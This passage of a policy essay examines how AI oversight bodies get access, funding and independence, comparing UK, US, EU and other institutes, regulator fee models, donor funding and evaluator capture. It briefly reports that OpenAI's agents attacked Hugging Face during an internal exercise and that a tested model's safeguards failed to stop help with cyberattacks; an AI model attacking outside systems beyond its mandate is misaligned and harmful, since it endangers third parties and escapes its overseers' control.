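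METR could investigate only what OpenAI chose to give it access to, and the later dispute over embedded evaluators shows that a promise of access gives little protection. OpenAI promised employee-like access in September and offered narrower access in November. It has not withdrawn access altogether, but neither the evaluators nor the government could hold it to the original promise.

Contact with employees also became more difficult. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the company had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.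 Whatever the reason for the dismissals, evaluators will find it harder to have frank conversations with staff. A legal right to interview staff in private, with protection against retaliation, would help more than a longer list of approved employees.

Amodei does not think voluntary testing is enough. In June 2026 he called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties and for a government agency with the power to block or withdraw models that pose an unacceptable risk, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. METR's work at Anthropic illustrates why such powers matter, because METR could publish its view that the models might have crossed a warning threshold but could not make the company respond.

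Compulsory access would leave a gap if it began too late. The American AI Security Act would give the NSA access before a model's release, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal exercise. To cover such cases, lawmakers would have to extend compulsory access to models that companies use only internally, and a court may have to decide whether the EU's Act already does so. Until then, evaluators will mostly depend on companies' invitations to see the earlier stages of development.

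## Who pays for oversight

Taxpayers cover most of the cost of testing AI models for governments. Independent evaluators rely mainly on donations, although Apollo Research now also has investors. AI companies let both government and independent testers use their models free of charge. Unlike American drug makers and nuclear operators, AI developers in Britain, the United States and the EU do not yet pay a regular fee towards their own oversight.

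### What governments spend

Governments announce money for different periods, so comparing the totals can mislead. By September 2024 the United States had announced less for its institute than Britain, the EU, Canada or Singapore, according to the Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers on AI Safety* (2024). Annual American funding was "middling at best", based on a guess that the EU's initial budget would last five years.

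| Institution | Published figure | Approximate yearly amount | Date and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66 million a year | $89 million | 2026, before the October Budget |
| US centre | Up to $10 million, plus part of a loan | $10 million to $15 million | Fiscal 2026, enacted |
| EU AI Office | 140 staff at about €146,000 each | $24 million | 2026, estimated from staff numbers |
| Singapore's institute | S$50 million over about five years | $8 million | 2022, for the university centre that hosts it |
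| Canada's institute | C$50 million over five years | $7 million | 2024, announced in the federal budget |
| Australia's institute | A$29.9 million | $5 million if spread over four years | Late 2025, announced |

Britain spends six to nine times as much as the United States, and its institute uses public computers that do not appear in its budget. The AI Office's figure is its number of staff multiplied by the yearly cost per post that the Commission used in its 2025 proposal. Only about 40 of those staff work in the safety unit, which would cost about $7 million a year at the same rate. The EU therefore spends roughly as much on supervising frontier models as Canada does on its whole institute.

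### Why the American figures differ

Congress gave the US centre "up to $10,000,000" for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, according to the wording quoted by Federal Budget IQ, so NIST could have spent less. The money came out of $55 million for NIST's AI research, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*.

The Institute for Progress puts the centre's funding at about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to federal IT. The loan covered fiscal 2025 and 2026. Its official purpose was narrower than the centre's current mandate, but it paid for testing tools and technical research. The higher figure better reflects what the centre could spend in 2026, though the centre can count on only the lower amount once the loan has run out.

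For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the centre has several possible budgets and no final one.

| Amount for fiscal 2027 | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $27 million | The administration's budget | Requested |
| Up to $15 million | House Appropriations Committee, May 2026 | Proposed |
| $20 million | Obernolte's bill to put the centre into law | Would permit spending but provide no money |
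| Up to $10 million, as a yearly rate | Temporary funding at the 2026 level | Likely level until 11 December 2026 |

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests $16 million on top of $11 million in existing funding. NIST would spend $11 million of the increase on rapid testing of American and foreign systems. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations, including work to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values".

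The increase would create 34 posts, from evaluation scientists to specialists in offensive hacking. NIST expected to fill them gradually, so it budgeted for the equivalent of 25 full-time staff in the first year. Their pay and benefits would come to $5.1 million, less than a third of the increase. Much of the rest would go on research contracts, other outside services and equipment. With the extra money, NIST planned to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 instead of four, and twelve instead of five by 2029.

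In June 2026, NIST officials gave the centre's proposed budget as $28 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows an increase of $17 million in NIST's AI budget, but the formal request shows $16 million. Gates and Szakal's slides probably use the 2026 level of $56 million as the baseline, whereas the request first raised that level by almost $1 million for inflation. The extra million is therefore more likely an accounting difference than a new commitment.

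The administration wanted to expand the centre while shrinking the agency around it. The AI increase was the only increase in NIST's request. NIST's total, excluding projects that individual members of Congress had chosen, would fall from $1,184 million to $854 million. The centre relies on NIST for hiring, contracts and buildings, so it might have to spend some of its new money replacing services that NIST could no longer provide.

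In April, advocacy groups asked the leaders of the appropriations committees for "full resourcing" of NIST's AI work, in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The House Appropriations Committee (2026) responded with up to $15 million for the centre, an increase of $5 million, but told NIST to use part of the money for grants on AI chip security and ways to verify the chips' location. These grants leave less of the increase for testing models. The same bill includes $275 million for research projects selected by members of Congress, about eighteen times the centre's maximum.

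On 12 November, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own draft text for a committee vote. NIST would receive $1.1 billion under the draft, according to the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The summary mentions AI among NIST's priorities but lists no amount for the centre.

Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, told members in June that he also wanted Obernolte's bill to authorise more than $20 million a year, Roll Call reported. The appropriations committees could still provide less.

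Meanwhile, the government is running on temporary funding. In June, Federal Budget IQ expected this to keep agencies at their 2026 levels. If so, the centre probably has less to spend than last year, because the loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026. Agencies generally cannot start new programmes on temporary funding, so the 34 posts have to wait.

The temporary funding ends on 11 December. Talks had stalled by 20 November, according to *The Topline* (2026), the law firm Steptoe's newsletter on federal spending. Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, wanted to extend the funding into early 2027, when her party would have more influence. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Steptoe also considered a shutdown increasingly possible. A shutdown could send many of the centre's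 testers home, but it would not stop companies from releasing models.

### What Britain's extra £120 million adds

The British government announced an "additional £120 million investment" in UK AISI on 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the announcement to recent security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models.

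UK AISI's baseline budget is £66 million a year, but HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not specify how many years the extra £120 million covers. If it covers three years, the budget would rise by £40 million to £106 million a year, or about $143 million. If it covers four, the budget would rise to £96 million a year. Spending it all in one year would nearly triple the budget, which is implausible because the institute was advertising only a handful of jobs that month.

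Three years is the most likely period, because the government's AI Economics Institute gets £23 million "over the next three years" in the same announcement. The calculation also assumes that the £66 million continues. If part of it ends, some of the £120 million will merely replace it.

techUK, a technology trade association, had asked for more funding for UK AISI in its Budget submission, according to its *Budget Bytes* (2026). Its members have good reason to support a public institute that tests models for free and has no power to give them orders. techUK also noted that the government's plan to develop independent AI assurance has no dedicated funding, so private auditors and evaluators will benefit less from the Budget than the institute will.

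### Is tax money dependable?

General taxation can easily fund oversight. Even the Institute for Progress's $84 million estimate for a fully equipped US centre is tiny compared with a national budget. Tax funding also means that an oversight body does not need money from the companies it examines.

The stability of government funding depends on how a country budgets. British departments receive spending plans that cover several years, so UK AISI can offer a researcher a two-year contract with some confidence. The US centre depends on a yearly decision that Congress regularly makes late. Its managers cannot responsibly hire 34 people in October when they may not know until spring whether they can pay them.

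The administration can ease this problem without waiting for Congress. The Institute for Progress estimates that NIST can reallocate about 70 per cent of its main research account. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-off expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year, and other agencies could pay the centre to run tests for them. These sources are better suited to buying computers than to employing permanent staff. Reallocating NIST's research money would also take it from the institute's other laboratories, which the administration has proposed cutting.

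Tax funding gives influence to whoever writes the budget. The American request directs money towards work on Chinese models and free speech, and a different government might choose other subjects. Voters can at least see those choices in a public document and object to them.

### How fees work at three American regulators

Fees move the cost of oversight from taxpayers to the industry. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of listed companies, all depend on fees but charge them in different ways.

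A drug company paid the FDA about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026 to review an application that included clinical data, plus a yearly fee for each approved product. Congress introduced these fees in 1992 because companies were waiting years for decisions. In return for the fees, the FDA hired more reviewers and accepted deadlines. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the median approval time for new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

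The FDA's drug-review deadlines may have reduced the quality of some decisions. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. FDA officials disputed the data, and the number of withdrawals was small. Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008) that patients gained far more years of life from earlier access than they could have lost to unsafe drugs.

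For the first ten years, the FDA could spend the fees on reviewing new drugs but not on monitoring drugs already on sale, where companies had less to gain from a faster regulator. The industry still negotiates the FDA's performance goals before Congress renews the fees every five years. AI developers who paid for testing would probably ask for deadlines too, and a testing body that agreed would need enough staff to avoid rushing tests as a deadline approached.

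The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must recover nearly all of its budget, which was about $944 million in fiscal 2025, from the companies it regulates. It charges each operating reactor roughly $5 million a year and bills for individual reviews by the hour, at a rate of $318 in fiscal 2025. This pays for inspectors even when nobody applies for a licence. But when the industry shrinks, fewer companies share the fixed costs, so in 2018 Congress limited the yearly charge per reactor.

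Critics argue that hourly bills discourage new reactor designs and give the commission little reason to finish quickly. Congress responded to the first complaint by requiring a lower rate, $148 an hour, for companies applying to build advanced reactors. It is harder to tell how fee funding affects safety, because Congress moved the commission almost entirely to fees in 1990, when American utilities had stopped ordering new plants.

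The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board collects most of its money from listed companies and securities brokers, in proportion to their size. The audit firms it inspects pay comparatively little, so they cannot cut off its funding. Even so, the board has not always been tough on them. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calculated in 2019 that the board had fined the four largest firms only $6.5 million in sixteen years.

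Fees did not protect the PCAOB from politicians either. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which approves the board's budget, cut it from $399.7 million in 2025 to $362.1 million in 2026. In 2025 the House also passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate dropped that provision.

The strongest evidence that fees change a regulator's conduct concerns the FDA, whose fees came with deadlines that companies had wanted. The terms attached to a fee may therefore matter more than who pays it.

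### Dividing an $84 million bill

Anthropic said in May 2026 that its revenue was running at $47 billion a year. The $84 million centre would cost about 0.18 per cent of that. The revenue figure projects recent sales over a full year, so the company may earn more or less, but even at half that revenue the centre would cost less than 0.4 per cent.

A fair levy would spread the cost across several developers. For example, if four companies had to raise $84 million between them, legislators could divide the bill by AI revenue, by the computing power used in training, or by the number of new models.

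| Developer | AI revenue | Share of training compute | New models | Levy by revenue | Levy by compute | Levy by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI company | $50 billion | 40% | 4 | $50 million | $33.6 million | $28 million |
| Cloud company with an AI division | $30 billion | 45% | 3 | $30 million | $37.8 million | $21 million |
| Fast-growing start-up | $3.5 billion | 10% | 2 | $3.5 million | $8.4 million | $14 million |
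| Open-weight developer | $0.5 billion | 5% | 3 | $0.5 million | $4.2 million | $21 million |

A levy based on revenue is the easiest for companies to afford. In this example, each pays 0.1 per cent. But the open-weight developer pays almost nothing, although its three models need as much testing as anyone else's. The cloud company could also argue for years about how much of its income comes from AI, since it sells AI together with storage, software and advertising.

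A levy based on computing power would more closely track which companies are building frontier models. But companies keep their training runs secret, so the body collecting the levy would need technical staff to check the figures. Companies could also lower their bills by using less computation to train a model and more when it answers.

A fee for each model would charge companies in line with the testing work they create, but it would take 4.2 per cent of the open-weight developer's revenue and less than 0.1 per cent of the large company's. It would also give companies a reason to call a new model an update to avoid the fee.

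Fees for each examination would also cover only a small part of the budget. In the earlier staffing example, one model took 60 weeks of specialist work. That is 2,400 hours, or about $763,000 at the nuclear regulator's hourly rate. Fees for twelve models would bring in about $9 million, or 11 per cent of the $84 million budget. The rest of the budget pays for costs such as building tests, writing standards and employing managers.

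The best arrangement is probably to set the oversight body's total budget first, charge a modest fee for each examination, and split the rest among companies in proportion to their revenue, exempting small ones. Setting the total first matters because AI revenue can change quickly, and a fixed percentage of it might give the body far more than it could sensibly spend in one year and too little after a downturn.

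The levy would also have to be compulsory, because a fee for each voluntary test would penalise the companies that cooperate.

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission charges the largest platforms up to 0.05 per cent of their worldwide yearly profit. Meta and TikTok challenged the way it calculated their bills, and in September 2025 an EU court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had set out its method in the wrong kind of legal act. The AI Act has no comparable levy on model developers. If the EU adds one, the AI Office may have to spend part of the proceeds defending it in court.

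### The donors behind independent evaluators

METR's largest publicised funding came through the Audacious Project, a group of donors organised by the conference organisation TED. In 2024 the project committed about $17 million to METR as part of a joint programme with the research organisation RAND. At the Institute for Progress's estimate of $350,000 per post, that would pay for about 49 people for one year. METR refuses payment from the companies it assesses, so it has to keep persuading donors that its work is worthwhile.

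Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, gave Apollo a start-up grant of about $1.5 million in 2023. It has also been a major supporter of SecureBio, one of Anthropic's outside evaluators. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is another important donor to AI safety organisations.

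A few wealthy donors therefore fund much of the field, and some of them have invested in the companies it examines. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part in it. A report that sharply reduced Anthropic's value could cost them money, though this does not show that either man has influenced an evaluator's findings.

Companies also give grants jointly. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropists to create the AI Safety Fund, worth more than $10 million, for outside research that includes evaluation methods. Pooling the money makes it harder for one company to punish a researcher for a finding it dislikes, although all four may dislike the same finding.

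Philanthropy works well for starting organisations but is less suitable for funding a permanent public duty. A donor can back an unproven team within weeks, and Apollo and METR were both small groups testing ideas that governments had barely considered. But a donor can also change priorities without explaining why, and an evaluator's senior staff may have to spend months replacing one large grant instead of testing.

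Donors can also attract suspicion when they pay for expertise inside government. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding a Horizon Institute for Public Service fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices. The fellows brought skills that Congress lacked, but critics accused the funder of steering lawmakers towards its own view of AI risk. An institute that accepted donor-funded staff would face the same accusation whenever it published an alarming result.

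### The proposed NIST Foundation

The EPIC Act would create a more formal way for private donors to fund the US centre. It would set up a NIST Foundation, a non-profit that could collect contributions from companies, philanthropies and others to support NIST's work. Sponsors introduced the bill in the previous Congress and again in the current one. It will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

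The Institute for Progress supports the proposal but says the centre would still need appropriations for its core work. It sees the foundation as a way to pay for large fellowship programmes and partnerships with companies. The foundation could probably set up a fellowship faster than NIST, since it would not have to wait for Congress or follow every federal hiring rule.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, already has a foundation of this kind, and one of its projects shows that such a foundation can fail to keep donors and researchers apart. Alcohol companies pledged about $68 million through the foundation towards a $100 million trial of moderate drinking. The NIH stopped the trial in 2018 after an internal review found that officials and researchers had solicited money from the industry and that the design seemed likely to favour a positive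 result.

A NIST Foundation would be safest if it financed work in which donors have no stake, such as training new evaluators. If OpenAI or Anthropic paid for a team that tested frontier models, routing the money through a non-profit would reassure few people. Donations would also be unlikely to fill the whole gap in the centre's budget, because Congress could respond to successful fundraising by appropriating less.

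### Model credits and other help in kind

The October Budget package included £100 million for a new British AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and monitor biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic offered the lab up to £200 million in model credits, nominally up to twice the government's contribution, which let its researchers use the companies' models for free.

HM Treasury's figure is a maximum, and the real contribution is smaller. Credits have value only if the lab uses them, and they cost the companies less than their face value. A company that charges £2 for work that costs it £1 in computing would spend £100 million to provide £200 million of credits. Credits also cannot pay for a virologist's salary or a secure laboratory.

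The offer is fairly harmless for the lab's stated purpose. The companies gain customers and goodwill, but they have little reason to interfere with the results because the lab's researchers will mainly use AI to look for dangerous organisms. The lab's tools may still come to depend on two suppliers. If the credits run out after staff have built their software around one company's models, the lab will have to pay that company's prices or rebuild the software.

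The risk is greater for an institute that tests the donor's own products. After an unwelcome report, a company could reduce the institute's free use of its models and blame a shortage of computing capacity. An outsider would struggle to disprove that claim.

UK AISI already uses both public and private support for its research. In July 2025 it launched the £15 million Alignment Project, a fund for outside research on controlling AI systems, with backers including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. These grants are not used to decide whether a particular model is safe, so company money is easier to defend there than in testing. For testing, an institute should keep enough cash to buy the computing it needs at the ordinary price, so that it can finish an evaluation even if the company ends its free access.

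## Independence from governments and from AI companies

Even an oversight body with a secure budget can come under pressure. A minister may dismiss its director or keep its reports secret, and a company may offer the body's best tester a job. The harm this does depends on which decisions the body controls.

### Three kinds of independence

An oversight body's findings are independent if the people who ran a test decide what to conclude and can report their conclusions to whoever needs to know. Its agenda is independent if it chooses which models and risks to study. Its funding and appointments are independent if nobody with a stake in the results can cut its budget or replace its leaders.

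A body can have one kind of independence without the others. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which forecasts the public finances, controls its findings but little else. A 2011 law gives it complete discretion over its forecasts and requires it to publish them, but forbids it to study the effects of any policy other than the government's. Although the Treasury funds the office and appoints its chair, with the consent of a parliamentary committee, the office's forecasts have often embarrassed the Treasury.

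METR chooses its own leaders and takes no payment from the companies it assesses. But when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI decided which dates METR could examine.

| Body | Who controls its findings | Who sets its agenda | Who controls its money and leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | The institute in practice, by custom | Ministers, while companies decide which unreleased models it sees | Ministers |
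| US centre | Administration officials since June 2026, according to unnamed sources | The Commerce Secretary | Congress and the administration |
| METR, when reviewing Anthropic | METR, subject to redactions | METR and Anthropic, by agreement | METR and its donors |
| Auditor under the Illinois law | The auditor | The law | The developer hires and pays the auditor |

### A new mission and two lost directors

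The US centre began with little formal independence, and since 2025 the administration has used its control over all three areas. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed the agenda first. When he renamed the AI Safety Institute in June 2025, he said in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and to compare American AI systems with those of foreign adversaries. It would also be the industry's main contact in government and help resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

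The centre stayed inside NIST, and this mission changed little when the centre was last renamed. NIST's current description is almost the same, but uses "SI" (super intelligence) in place of "AI".

In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Oduro (2025) argued that the new mission favoured industry over the academics and civil society groups that the institute had promised to work with. But she also described an earlier narrowing under President Biden. In November 2023 NIST proposed a working group on society and technology, which later became a group on safety and security.

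An elected government may reasonably set the priorities of a body it pays for. The more serious problem is that the same small staff must both look for dangerous faults in American models and help protect the companies that build those models from foreign regulators.

In April 2026 the centre's new director, Collin Burns, left after four days. The White House asked him to resign when it realised that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. His departure is undisputed, but the explanation for it comes mainly from unnamed officials. If it is correct, the White House rejected him for experience that would have helped him do the job.

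His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months, and the administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. In a letter to Lutnick, Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) wrote that public reporting indicated the White House had forced out both men. MeriTalk and NDTV reported only that Fall had resigned, so his departure is weaker evidence of political interference than Burns's.

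NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of the centre and was still doing both jobs in November. An acting head can keep tests running but may find it harder to defend an unpopular report, because the administration could name a replacement at any time.

### The halt in public reports

In June 2026, the administration extended its control to the publication of the centre's findings. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the president's executive order of 2 June. This account comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, whose article Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They said that the centre was still testing models internally and that White House officials had made it remove an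 announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and xAI.

Some secrecy may be justified. The order tells the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cyber security agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. A detailed public report on those abilities could help an attacker choose a model. But a blanket halt also covers results that would help businesses avoid an unsafe product.

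The halt was not complete. On 17 July the centre published its findings on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's hacking abilities as similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment by the centre and UK AISI, then covered another Chinese model. If officials applied the halt only to American models, the public would have a one-sided picture of which models are dangerous.

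Members of both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and another White House official on 26 June. He supported a larger role for the NSA but asked them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible".

Khanna's letter followed on 13 August with a different main complaint. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told the centre to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions and, "as appropriate", to publish the results. Khanna wrote that recent reports on Chinese models no longer covered this, and NIST's summary of the GLM-5.2 findings doesn't mention it. It is unclear why officials would suppress criticism of China that the administration had asked for, so a staff shortage or a change of priorities may better explain the omission.

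Letters are a weak way to get an answer. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained in October that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026) does not mention the centre, but the Commerce Department runs it. Democrats will control House committees from January 2027 and could then use subpoenas.

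### Reporting to the White House

In October 2026 a White House official told The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

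The Associated Press story of 8 November, carried by ABC News, about informal reporting to a White House office relied on two former officials who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The two reports are consistent, but both rely on unnamed sources and the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions, so it is uncertain whether the three officials have moved.

Critics told the agency that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed the centre's conclusions. There is better support for the concern that officials have withheld reports. An informal arrangement makes this harder to trace because there may be no written order that identifies who gave it.

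Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Events in June partly support this argument. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes how the administration imposed export controls that made Anthropic withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The centre appears to have tested the technology days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on it. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* suggests that the centre's work had little influence on the decision. Staff who worked in the White House might at least be present when such decisions are made.

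Prominence would help most if the centre could also publish its findings. Otherwise its staff might persuade the president's advisers in private, but outside scientists could not check whether the advisers had described the evidence correctly.

### UK AISI and its change of name

Britain's institute publishes regularly and is close to the government. It is part of a ministry, and its interim director in mid-2026 came from GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. Jade Leung advised the prime minister on AI while she was the institute's chief technology officer.

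The AI Security Institute still publishes under its own name. In July 2026 it reported how well two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, could carry out cyberattacks. It also influences companies' own reports. Transformer noted that documents published with recent OpenAI and Anthropic models listed several vulnerabilities found by the institute and none found by the US centre. But the institute publishes with ministers' support, and a less supportive minister could probably stop publication without asking Parliament.

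Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, used his control over the agenda in February 2025, when he renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech and would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025). The team's subjects included the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Kyle also insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had concentrated on security from the start.

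The evidence suggests a modest change. The government's founding plan for the institute, published in November 2023, included biased outputs and discrimination among the subjects it would test, so the 2025 announcement did narrow the institute's scope. But research on AI's effects on society continued. Later in 2025, institute researchers helped run the experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which almost 77,000 people discussed politics with AI models. Without figures for staff time before and after the change, it is hard to tell how much work on bias the institute gave up.

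On the day he renamed the institute, Kyle announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore how its Claude models could improve public services. The minister responsible for testing Anthropic's models therefore had a reason to want good relations with the company.

### How capture happens

An oversight body is captured when it serves the interests of those it oversees. This can happen without bribery. Staff can come to share a company's view of what is reasonable because they used to work there, depend on its help or hope to join it later.

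A case from financial auditing shows the risk of inspectors taking jobs at the firms they inspect. In 2015 the accounting firm KPMG hired an inspector from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. He brought confidential information about which of KPMG's audits the board planned to examine. Others at the board leaked later lists, and KPMG staff used the information to improve their paperwork before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating in internal training exams.

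Studies of credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, show subtler effects. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia found in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016) that analysts who later joined a company they rated had inflated its ratings before they moved, but not their ratings of other companies. However, Kempf found in *The Job Rating Game* (2020) that analysts who left Moody's for investment banks had generally been more accurate than their colleagues. The prospect of a better job may encourage good work while tempting people to be lenient towards the employer they hope to join.

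AI oversight depends heavily on people moving between AI companies and government. Paul Christiano ran OpenAI's language model alignment team before becoming the US institute's head of AI safety in 2024, according to FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership*. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. Neither move is evidence of bias, and Christiano's experience is one reason people in Washington respect the centre's technical work.

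People who move from oversight organisations to an AI company can also make the company more open. Mikita Balesni worked at Apollo Research and Tomek Korbak at UK AISI before they joined OpenAI. Both believe that OpenAI dismissed them over their contact with outside evaluators.

Companies also have influence through access, which they can reduce after a critical report. The US centre may also depend on them for political support. When the White House restricted the centre's public work, OpenAI asked for the centre to receive more resources and told officials that the centre's power was worth preserving. OpenAI may sincerely want a competent tester, but the centre's staff could hesitate to publish a harsh report about one of their few powerful defenders.

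Relying on company expertise can be dangerous even when everyone is honest. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets Boeing employees do much of its certification work on new aircraft. During the development of the 737 MAX, Boeing made an automatic flight-control system much more powerful, but key officials at the agency did not know this when they approved the aircraft. The system contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. An AI institute could make a similar mistake if it let a developer decide which late changes to a model called for new tests.

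### When the company pays its auditor

An auditor chosen by the company it audits can lose the contract by being too strict. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for services other than auditing, and approved accounts that hid large debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit.

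Yet researchers have not always found that such fees corrupt audits. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found that auditors who earned more from consulting were no less likely to warn that a company might fail. The researchers suggested that fear of lawsuits and lost reputation outweighed the value of the fees.

Those fears may restrain AI auditors less than financial auditors. When a company goes bankrupt soon after a clean audit, investors know that something went wrong and can sue. A dangerous AI model might cause no visible harm for years, and it would be hard to prove that a better audit would have prevented it.

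An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat gives more discouraging evidence on company-paid auditing, but it also tested a solution. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors reported 7 per cent of plants as exceeding the limit for particulates, when the true share was 59 per cent.

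The researchers randomly assigned auditors to a randomly selected group of factories and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. They also had other technicians repeat some of the measurements and, in the second year, paid auditors more for accurate readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

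The experiment tested all these changes together, so it does not show how much assigning the auditors would achieve on its own. The repeat measurements may be the hardest part to copy in AI auditing, because two competent auditors may disagree about whether a company's safeguards are adequate, whereas a second technician can simply measure the smoke from the same chimney.

### What the remedies cost

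Fixed terms make it harder to punish a director for an unwelcome finding, but also harder to remove one who is doing the job badly. They may also offer less protection than they appear to. Members of the US National Transportation Safety Board serve five-year terms, and the law lets the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump nevertheless dismissed the vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. A fixed term would still have helped Burns by making the White House give a legal reason for removing him.

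A duty to publish would address the events of June 2026 more directly. Congress could require the centre to release a summary of each assessment within, say, 60 days, and put dangerous details in a classified annex. An official who wanted to withhold the summary would have to sign a public notice saying so. The centre would need staff to write and clear these reports, and disputes about what to classify could slow other work. Companies might also share less with a tester that must publish, but UK AISI publishes often and still gets unusually good access, so this risk looks manageable.

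Cooling-off periods make people wait before they move between an oversight body and a company it oversees. American law makes members of an audit team wait a year before taking a senior finance job at the company they audited. Former federal officials may not represent a company in a specific matter they handled, and senior ones must wait a year before lobbying their old agency. Neither restriction stops a government tester from joining an AI company the day after leaving government.

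A longer wait would deter some people from joining public institutes. A researcher who expected to earn $1 million at a company after two years in government might refuse the government job if it meant another year on much lower pay. An institute could lose fewer recruits by paying people while they wait. Paying 20 departing researchers a year up to £145,000 each would cost UK AISI at most £2.9 million, or about 4 per cent of its £66 million budget. A six-month wait would cost half as much and might be enough, since knowledge of unpublished tests goes out of date quickly.

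The rule should apply only to companies whose models the person has tested. When company staff move into government, it is usually better to bar them from working on their former employer's models for a time than to refuse to hire them. A ban on hiring former company staff would have kept both Christiano and Leung out of government.

If an independent agency assigned auditors, companies could not choose lenient ones. The agency would have to know which auditors were competent, check them for conflicts of interest and collect the fees. This could take weeks, and because so few auditors are qualified, the next one available might know nothing about a subject the audit had to cover, such as biological weapons. A practical compromise would be for the agency to offer each company two or three suitable auditors and limit how many years in a row it could keep the same one.

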